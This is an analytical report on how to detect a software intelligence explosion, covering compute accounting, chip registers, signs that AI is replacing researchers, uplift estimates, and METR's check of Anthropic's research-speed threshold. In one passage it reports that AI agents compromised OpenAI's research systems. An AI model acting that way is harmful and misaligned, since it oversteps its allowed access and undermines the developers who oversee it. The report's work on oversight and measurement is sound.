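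When σ is above 1, more thinking always helps, and an explosion can occur on existing chips if φ + λ is greater than 1. Earlier research found that possible, though on imperfect evidence. When σ is below 1, research effort cannot rise past a ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to be greater than 1. But then human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

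The estimate of σ is based on how companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from various years between 2014 and 2024. The companies shifted their budgets heavily towards compute, which implies that it was a good substitute for researchers, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then tested the assumption that what matters is how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Those models keep growing, so each such experiment has become more expensive, even though computing has become cheaper. Under this assumption, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more of these large experiments.

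The same weak data therefore support opposite conclusions. The companies did not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of their training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments rather than final training runs. The exact fraction matters less than the assumption that it never changed, which implies that every company could run the same number of full-size experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

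The main question is whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If researchers can predict how a method will perform in a full-size model from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test would need. If that ratio stays fixed, the bottleneck in the second model remains, because the tests still have to grow as AI models do, but it could disappear if tests kept shrinking relative to full-size models. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small scales already works in some cases, and that further research might improve it. They also accept that small experiments may reveal little about ever larger models, and conclude that only more data can settle the question.

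Automated researchers would probably get better at designing small experiments, since they would have a very strong incentive to. Nobody knows whether they would improve fast enough.

If experiments need ever more compute, the stock limits the speed of a software explosion and is well worth tracking. A government could then slow an explosion by restricting the chips available for research. If experiments don't need ever more compute, a developer could make several years' worth of progress on the chips it already has, and tracking the stock would reveal very little. Until someone settles the question, fast growth in a developer's computing power is a reason for concern, but slow growth doesn't rule out an explosion.

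### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had nevertheless moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world stock. If the upper figure is right, most of China's AI computing power was smuggled.

Smuggling distorts national totals much more than the world total. When Nvidia sells a chip to a distributor who later diverts it, Nvidia still records the revenue, so the chip is counted, but in the wrong country. Smuggling would therefore be a problem for a treaty that limited each country's chips, but not for a tripwire on world computing power.

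China's own chips create a bigger gap in the data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power by rated speed, which may overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. Epoch AI takes its Huawei figures from outside analysts, and its shipment table lists exactly 150,000 Ascend 910C chips in every quarter of 2025. Real shipments cannot have been that regular. A sudden rise in production would not appear in the table until the analysts revised their estimates.

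For now, this would not hide much, because the amounts are small. Huawei accounted for about 3% of the computing power shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

### Number formats and accounting lives

A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on numbers with half as many bits. If statisticians rated new chips on 4-bit operations but kept the 8-bit figures for existing ones, they would roughly double the new chips' measured performance without any physical change. They should rate every chip, including the H100 they use as the unit, in the same number format, and recalculate past years whenever they change that format.

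Counting operations also leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Both matter especially for AI agents, which must keep a lot of information in memory. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A threshold set in H100-equivalents could therefore underestimate how many automated researchers the new chips can run.

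Company accounts are a poor source of data on when chips are retired. Accountants spread the cost of a chip over an assumed useful life, which may be longer or shorter than the time it runs. If a company buys a chip for $30,000 and assumes it will last six years, it records a cost of $5,000 a year. If it later changes the assumption to three years, the annual cost doubles and the chip's book value falls faster, although the chip does the same work. An index based on book values would show a decline in computing power that hadn't happened, and it would count fully depreciated chips as zero even though they may have years of useful work left.

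### Registering chips and checking their location

A register would replace many of these estimates with records. It would list each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report when they sold, moved or scrapped a chip. Governments would then know how many chips had been retired, which is a term in the inventory formula, and they could track rented capacity if owners also had to name their large tenants. The number of chips is manageable, since Nvidia sold roughly 7 million chips of its two main generations in about three years, far fewer than the cars that governments already register.

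Location checks would make it harder for owners to register a false location for their chips. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds must come from a chip less than 500 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster. The method fails if somebody extracts the key and puts it in another device.

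US lawmakers have approached location checks mainly as a way to enforce export controls. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act for that purpose in May 2025. Checks that covered only exported chips would help against smuggling but would leave out the American data centres that hold most of the stock. Even a complete register with perfect location checks would not show what the chips were computing.

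## Machines replacing researchers

The earliest sign of a software intelligence explosion could be AI systems doing the work of an AI company's researchers. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, many of its results are easy to score, and AI companies know this work better than any other. Success would also give a company a large lead over its competitors.

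*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another reason to watch the research process as well as the speed of progress. In its model, improvements can start to compound from one generation of AI to the next before anyone notices progress speeding up, and rapid progress can have causes other than compounding.

Replacing researchers with AI does not guarantee a "self-sustaining acceleration", which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as AI speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Even fully automated research might not achieve that if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. A tripwire based on the replacement of researchers would therefore give early warning, but it would sometimes be a false alarm.

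A law would also need to avoid the popular phrase "recursive self-improvement". Whitfill and Cunningham point out that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for fully autonomous improvement. Under the first definition, AI has already crossed the threshold.

### Private records

Outsiders can estimate a company's headcount from LinkedIn, but they can't see its staff's working hours, its research budget or the jobs running on its chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures that would draw on such records, and rates how sensitive each one is. It rates the division of computing power as highly sensitive, because this would show competitors how much computing power a company has and how productively the company uses it. In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing even the compute they used for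 pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

The paper suggests that companies report some of these figures to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry totals published. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an explosion at one company. A company that fears intervention has a reason to understate its automation whether or not reporting is mandatory, so outside auditors would need access to the underlying records.

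### Why headcount may rise until the end

The simplest measure is the number of AI researchers at each leading company, split by team and seniority. It excludes marketing staff, legal staff and people who build products on existing models. A fall could mean that AI now lets a few researchers do the work of many, or only that the company has lost funding or changed its strategy.

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The number of researchers may have grown at a different rate, but these figures show no sign that companies need fewer people.

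We should expect this even if automation is going well. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of a researcher's time, and AI cuts that to 10. The researcher can now complete ten projects in the time that one used to take. If the company has enough ideas and chips, each new researcher is worth more to it than before, so it hires. In the table, we assume that each time the human hours per project halve, the company wants about 2.3 times as many projects.

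| Share of the work AI does | Human hours per project | Projects under way | Researchers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 50 | 2,300 | 1,150 |
| 90% | 10 | 15,800 | 1,580 |
| 99% | 1 | 251,000 | 2,510 |
| 100% | 0 | Limited only by chips | 0 |

The number of human researchers peaks just before it collapses, so a tripwire set at a 20% fall would go off when almost nothing was left to automate.

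A shortage of chips would make the number of researchers fall sooner. If the company in this example could run only 10,000 projects at once, it would need 100 researchers when AI did 99% of the work. Headcount therefore depends on computing power as well as what AI can do.

Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, for the same reason. They also warn that many of their measures lag behind events. If AI did nearly all the research but people still chose the direction of the research, progress might hardly speed up. Automating that last task could accelerate progress dramatically but barely change the measures.

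A widening gap between researchers might show up earlier. If those who use AI well start to achieve far more than others, their salaries or compute budgets may grow faster than their colleagues'. But a researcher's performance is hard to measure, since years of apparent failure can precede a breakthrough.

### How researchers spend their time

How researchers spend their time will probably change before the number of researchers does. Software could record their screens, and AI could sort the recordings into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI's output. If researchers wrote less code themselves and spent more time directing and reviewing AI, that would be strong evidence of automation.

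The records would miss any thinking done away from a screen, and a new company priority could change how people spend their time without any change in AI. Employees might also object to the surveillance. The records still seem a better early indicator than headcount, which would stay the same even if researchers handed nine tenths of their work to AI.

### Where the chips and the money go

Companies already keep careful records of how they use their computing power. The useful comparison is between inference (running a trained model) for the company's own staff and inference for its customers. If staff use grows much faster than customer use, AI is probably doing more of the research, but if both double, the company may simply be growing.

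In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as evidence that AI has become much more valuable in research. But in the passage they quote, OpenAI doesn't give the starting share. A 100-fold rise could be from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would mean very different things.

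The division of compute can also shift for reasons unrelated to automation. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after AI agents compromised its research systems. The compute it used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, fell sharply. An interruption like this raises the share of compute that goes to coding agents even if researchers use them no more than before.

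The capital share of research spending combines people and chips in one number:

capital share of research spending = (compute costs for research ÷ all research spending) × 100

As AI takes over work, the ratio of a company's compute spending to its salary spending should rise. Accountants could easily calculate this ratio from existing budgets, but a rise has several possible causes. The example below starts with a company that spends $1 billion on researchers, $2 billion on compute, and nothing else.

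| What changes | Researchers' pay | Compute | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | 67% |
| The company buys twice as many chips for larger training runs | $1.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 80% |
| A shortage doubles the price of the same chips | $1.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 80% |
| AI on existing chips replaces half of the researchers | $0.5 billion | $2.0 billion | 80% |

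AI replaces people only in the last row. In the second row, the same people do the same work with more chips. The budgets Whitfill and Wu studied shifted in the same way, mostly while AI could still do little research.

The capital share can also miss automation. If AI made the remaining researchers so valuable that their pay doubled, the share could stay flat or fall. Chan and colleagues suggest also looking at how compute is divided, which would at least separate spending on AI workers from spending on training. A tripwire could require both a higher share of compute for internal inference and fewer human hours per project, so that larger training runs alone would not trigger it.

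### Compute efficiency as a check

If automated research works, the compute needed to reach a fixed test score should fall faster than before. Chan and colleagues propose tracking this compute for both training and inference, though better data or larger training runs could also make it fall faster. The measure does not cover the highest score that any model can reach, which might not rise at all.

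Current estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency vary too widely to support a precise threshold. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold when all stages of development are included. They also report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If a regulator set the threshold at sixfold a year, whether developers had already crossed it could depend on the method used to estimate the gains.

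Part of the disagreement comes from scale. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs but 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A company that simply trained larger models could therefore seem to be improving its methods faster.

A burst of efficiency gains may also be short-lived. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and further improvements could bring that reduction to at most 50%. A regulator would need to see the faster pace continue before treating it as a takeoff.

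### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that staff approved and added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic cannot trace the origin of every line and some of the remaining code came from other automatic tools.

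But the share of lines AI writes can differ from the share of research it does. The measure gives a subtle change to a training method no more weight than routine code of the same length, and it leaves out the work of the engineers who decided what to build and checked the result. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. The share is also already near 100%, so it can rise little further however much AI improves.

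Another Anthropic figure would suit a tripwire better. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. This figure covers more than code, but it still depends on how the company divides the work into tasks and weights them. If AI took over the easiest quarter of the work first, the remaining three quarters could take much longer.

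The figure also shows that such a measure might give little lead time. If the share kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would go from 26% to 90% in about 13 months. If it kept nearly doubling every month, as it did on average from March to August, it would get there in less than two months, and a regulator that received only quarterly reports could miss the whole rise.

Anthropic also tested whether AI could choose the next step in a research project, which is harder to automate than coding. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

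Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly, so these percentages do not mean that AI now has better judgement than researchers. On 127 other moments when the human's choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another Claude model judged both tests, and it could see how each session had turned out.

In a more complete trial, AI agents worked on how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed 23% of the performance gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours and cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

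### OpenAI's account

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. Measured by hours, agents would account for three quarters of the work, but an hour of agent time could produce a discovery or nothing. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge the results, and high-level planning is a very small fraction of what the agents write.

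The median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of inference a day, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000. These figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs could be quite different. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 by late August, and guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If a new model costs more per word, spending can jump without any increase in use.

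OpenAI also found that its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. It notes that its available compute had also grown significantly, so agents may not explain the whole increase. Success rates rose too, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

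The report counts anyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including managers and people who build infrastructure. It covers most but not all use of coding agents. It also omits the two numbers that would help most with a tripwire, which are OpenAI's split of research spending between people and compute and the share of its research that agents complete without help.

### Asking people how much AI helps

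Uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's output. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students.

METR asked about speed and value separately. With AI, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may not matter much to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. On one of the value questions, respondents put the increase at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

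Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they remembered an earlier METR study in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

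Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

### An experiment that developers would not join

An experiment can measure how AI affects the speed of work without relying on people's opinions. In METR's design, software developers list the tasks they plan to do, METR randomly decides whether they may use AI for each one, and the developers record how long each task takes. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

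METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the true effect could have been anything from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

METR (2026) considers these results unreliable because more developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants ran several agents at once and found it hard to record how long each task took.

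The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. This problem will get worse as AI improves, so such an experiment would be least reliable when a tripwire was close to its threshold. The refusals could themselves be an indicator. If METR offered the same pay every year, it could track how many developers would still accept a week without AI.

### Calculating uplift from code

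Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, took a different approach in July 2026. Anthropic had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per person per day as before. Kwa assumed that research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, such as thinking and running experiments:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β)

β is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of M and everything else stays the same, then

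uplift = M^β

Kwa set β at one half, which gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. This estimate depends heavily on β and on how much of the new code is real progress.

| Increase in useful code | Uplift if β = 0.25 | If β = 0.5 | If β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8× (every line is as useful as before) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 4.4× (AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
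| 2.5× (much of the new code also has little value) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The figure of 1.83 comes from METR's early-2025 experiment and is very uncertain. The last row follows a guess by Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who thinks that an uplift of two is plausible but that no single metric can establish it. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

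Kwa found that the estimated uplift hardly changes even if more code is of little use without more ideas. If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers should have shifted their time to other work. To produce eight times as much code in the time left, they must have become about 23 times as fast at coding, which freed many hours for other work and gives an estimated uplift of 2.75. If code and other work are good substitutes, researchers should have spent more time coding and would need to be only about five times as fast, which gives an estimated uplift of 2.91.

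But researchers would spend 17% of their time on coding in the first case and 83% in the second, so Anthropic could find out which is closer to the truth by tracking how its staff spend their time. The method also assumes that researchers choose their tasks to advance research, but some may write more code with AI because it is fun.

An uplift in researchers' speed accelerates the whole research process by a smaller factor, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses a rough formula in which overall speed is uplift^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same amount of compute, an uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

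Others put that last number higher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling the pace of AI progress would take an uplift of about 5x, and criticises an estimate from Anthropic that implies about 40x. So if Anthropic's staff were four times as productive, the pace of its progress might already have doubled or might be far from doubling. METR has since done its own assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic.

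### From uplift to a self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how much uplift an explosion would need. In their model, AI progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. The return to research is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
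2. The response of research to AI is the proportional increase in research effort when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. This is the least certain of the three.
3. The response of AI to efficiency is about 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index.

The second number must therefore be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. The best Claude model in their comparison scored 16 points more than one released in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear benefit. If staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. To reach 15% per point, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

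The paper concludes that AI was not yet causing a self-sustaining acceleration, although the effect seemed to be growing. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent jump. If staff were only 1.3 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16, the later gain was about 15% per point, roughly the threshold.

The return to research matters just as much. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. At 1.9, the threshold falls to about 8%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. But the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to people's work, which is one part of research effort. We therefore cannot yet tell from this calculation whether we are above or below the threshold.

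To help settle the question, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish:

- how much compute they have used to train each model since 2024, so that outsiders can estimate algorithmic progress;
- how many researchers and engineers they employ at each level of seniority;
- how much they spend on experiments, on data and on AI that does research;
- what share of technical advances comes from AI.

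The paper found no public data on the share of a company's research budget that goes to running AI for research. This share would be especially useful to know because an efficient company will spend more on whatever helps research most. In the paper's model, the response of research to AI equals this share multiplied by a number between about 0.15 and 0.3. AI labour would therefore have to take between half and all of the research budget to reach the 15% threshold.

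That suggests a possible tripwire at, say, a quarter of the budget, which would leave some lead time. But the range of 0.15 to 0.3 comes from old studies and fits the other evidence badly. A gain of 9% per point would mean AI labour already takes roughly 30% to 60% of the budget, while Cunningham and colleagues think its share is probably still low. Either the reported uplift is too high or a better model is worth more than those studies suggest.

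Companies could also test directly whether people or chips limit their research. Ideally, they would give teams random amounts of each, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the estimated gain from doubling researchers fell towards zero over several years, extra researchers, human or AI, would no longer be speeding up research.

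### Researchers outside AI

Governments also count researchers in universities and all kinds of companies. They usually follow the Frascati Manual, an international standard that defines researchers as professionals who create new knowledge and converts part-time work into full-time equivalents. Chan and colleagues note that the US researcher population took seven decades to grow 100-fold, or about 7% a year. They calculate that at full automation, an AI company's automated research workforce could grow by the same factor in months or years.

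Official figures cannot yet show whether coding agents have replaced researchers, because they come out far too slowly. The US government's main survey of company research normally takes more than a year to produce results, so the figures available in late 2026 mostly describe 2024 or earlier, before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

National counts of researchers would not reveal a software intelligence explosion even if they were published every week. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, while the United States has well over a million. If AI replaced every researcher at those companies, the national total would fall by less than 1%, which an ordinary year's growth could easily offset.

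Official statistics are better suited to detecting the broad replacement of human labour, and other evidence shows little sign of that either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. Payroll records and advertisements for research jobs would give a faster signal than the official count, though cuts to research budgets would also affect them.

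## Anthropic's research-speed threshold and METR's check of it

Anthropic already has a tripwire for the speed of its own research. By early November 2026, opinions differed on whether the company had crossed that threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by July, and a METR researcher, giving a personal opinion, thought the company seemed to have crossed it already.

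### A doubling of progress

The threshold is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle risks from its models. The version in force since July 2026 calls it "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
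2. The doubling is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The words "or expects" give the rule some lead time, because a forecast is enough to trigger it. They also make the company's own forecasts part of the indicator.

The factor of two is relative to a past pace of research, not to the pace research would have today without AI. Suppose ideas have become harder to find, so that progress without AI would have slowed to 0.8 times its old rate. If progress is actually running at 1.8 times the old rate, AI has made it more than twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but the threshold has not been crossed.

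In 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for the same danger.

| Company and level | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice its fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An AI research scientist better than any human, or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
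| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI's fivefold threshold would be easier to apply than Anthropic's, since ordinary measurement error could hardly produce a fivefold speed-up that lasted for months. But a company that waited to reach that threshold would have much less time to respond.

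### Two risk reports

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the dangers of its models. In a February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the section containing this argument and did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion.

Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because it had few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more serious problem was that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely, a possibility the July threshold covers.

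METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, such as METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

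Anthropic's next report came out on 14 August and covered events up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on its 186 pages, notes that the company rated the risk from automated research "low", but less confidently than before. Its best tests of research tasks had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but had not yet doubled its speed.

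Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From other figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because a reader of the public version could have taken the figure to be 1.3.

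Letting a company judge its own tripwire is a basic problem. Anthropic chose the indicators, calculated them and decided how to describe a result that was almost exactly at the threshold. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's report but had not done so.

METR reviewed the section anyway, as part of a larger investigation, and published its findings on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning should come before the danger. But the public learned of the possible crossing 113 days after 15 July. At twice the old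 pace, research would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months.

### Eleven weeks of access

The larger investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

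Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores that Anthropic had recorded.

Those scores were still very useful because METR could date each model from the day most Anthropic employees got access to it, even if the public never did. An outsider who watches only product launches may be a model behind, which matters a great deal when the newest model is helping to build the next one.

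### How the index works

METR's main published measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. The index places models and tests on a single scale. In its basic form, the share of a test that a model gets right depends on the gap between the model's score and the test's difficulty:

share correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (model's score − test's difficulty)))

The number s is how sharply results on that test improve as models get better. A model whose score equals the test's difficulty gets half of it right. Analysts fit all the scores and difficulties together, which lets them compare models that never took the same test.

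Anthropic's version covers around 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few tests link the internal data to Epoch AI's public data, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots scores against time, fits one line to the earlier scores and another to the later scores, and divides the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year and then by 19, the ratio would be 1.9.

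### The estimate of 1.9

METR compared growth in AECI since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main estimate was a ratio of 1.9, but other reasonable choices gave quite different results.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
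| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic's threshold of two is inside the confidence interval. The interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. If it covered all the uncertainty, the true ratio would be about as likely to be above two as below it.

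The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. These assumptions matter because the index has no natural unit like the metre or the kilowatt-hour. Suppose models gained 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, but the hardest tests were closer together in difficulty than the index implied. The 19 points might then be equal to only 11 of the earlier ones, and the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.1. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which is right.

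METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their earlier progress look too fast. The first explanation would weaken the case that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, while the second would leave it mostly intact.

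Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. *Over eight months of progress in two* had suggested earlier that Claude Mythos Preview might have scored so well partly because it was unusually large, in which case progress could later return to a slower pace. The newer models made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

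Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results somebody can score. A model could get much better at these tasks without getting much better at deciding which research problem to work on.

### Twice as fast as when?

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair short summary, but METR's baseline is a nineteen-month average, and the result depends on which months the average includes.

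Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index had already started rising 90% faster in April 2024. If the baseline were the two years before that, the pace of progress would have nearly doubled before AI could do much research. Multiplying Epoch AI's increase by METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers would put the recent pace at about 2.7 times the pace before April 2024.

Anthropic's rule avoids that false alarm by using the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. But someone still has to decide how long a burst of progress must last to count as sustained and when AI's contribution became large. METR's baseline ends eight months after Anthropic launched Claude Code. If AI was already speeding up research in those months, the baseline is too high and the ratio is too low. The error is probably small, since METR's early-2025 experiment found that AI slowed developers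 down.

A different error would raise the ratio. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, so a return to its usual pace could look like acceleration. The company could have reduced this problem by publishing the baseline in index points per year when it adopted the threshold.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

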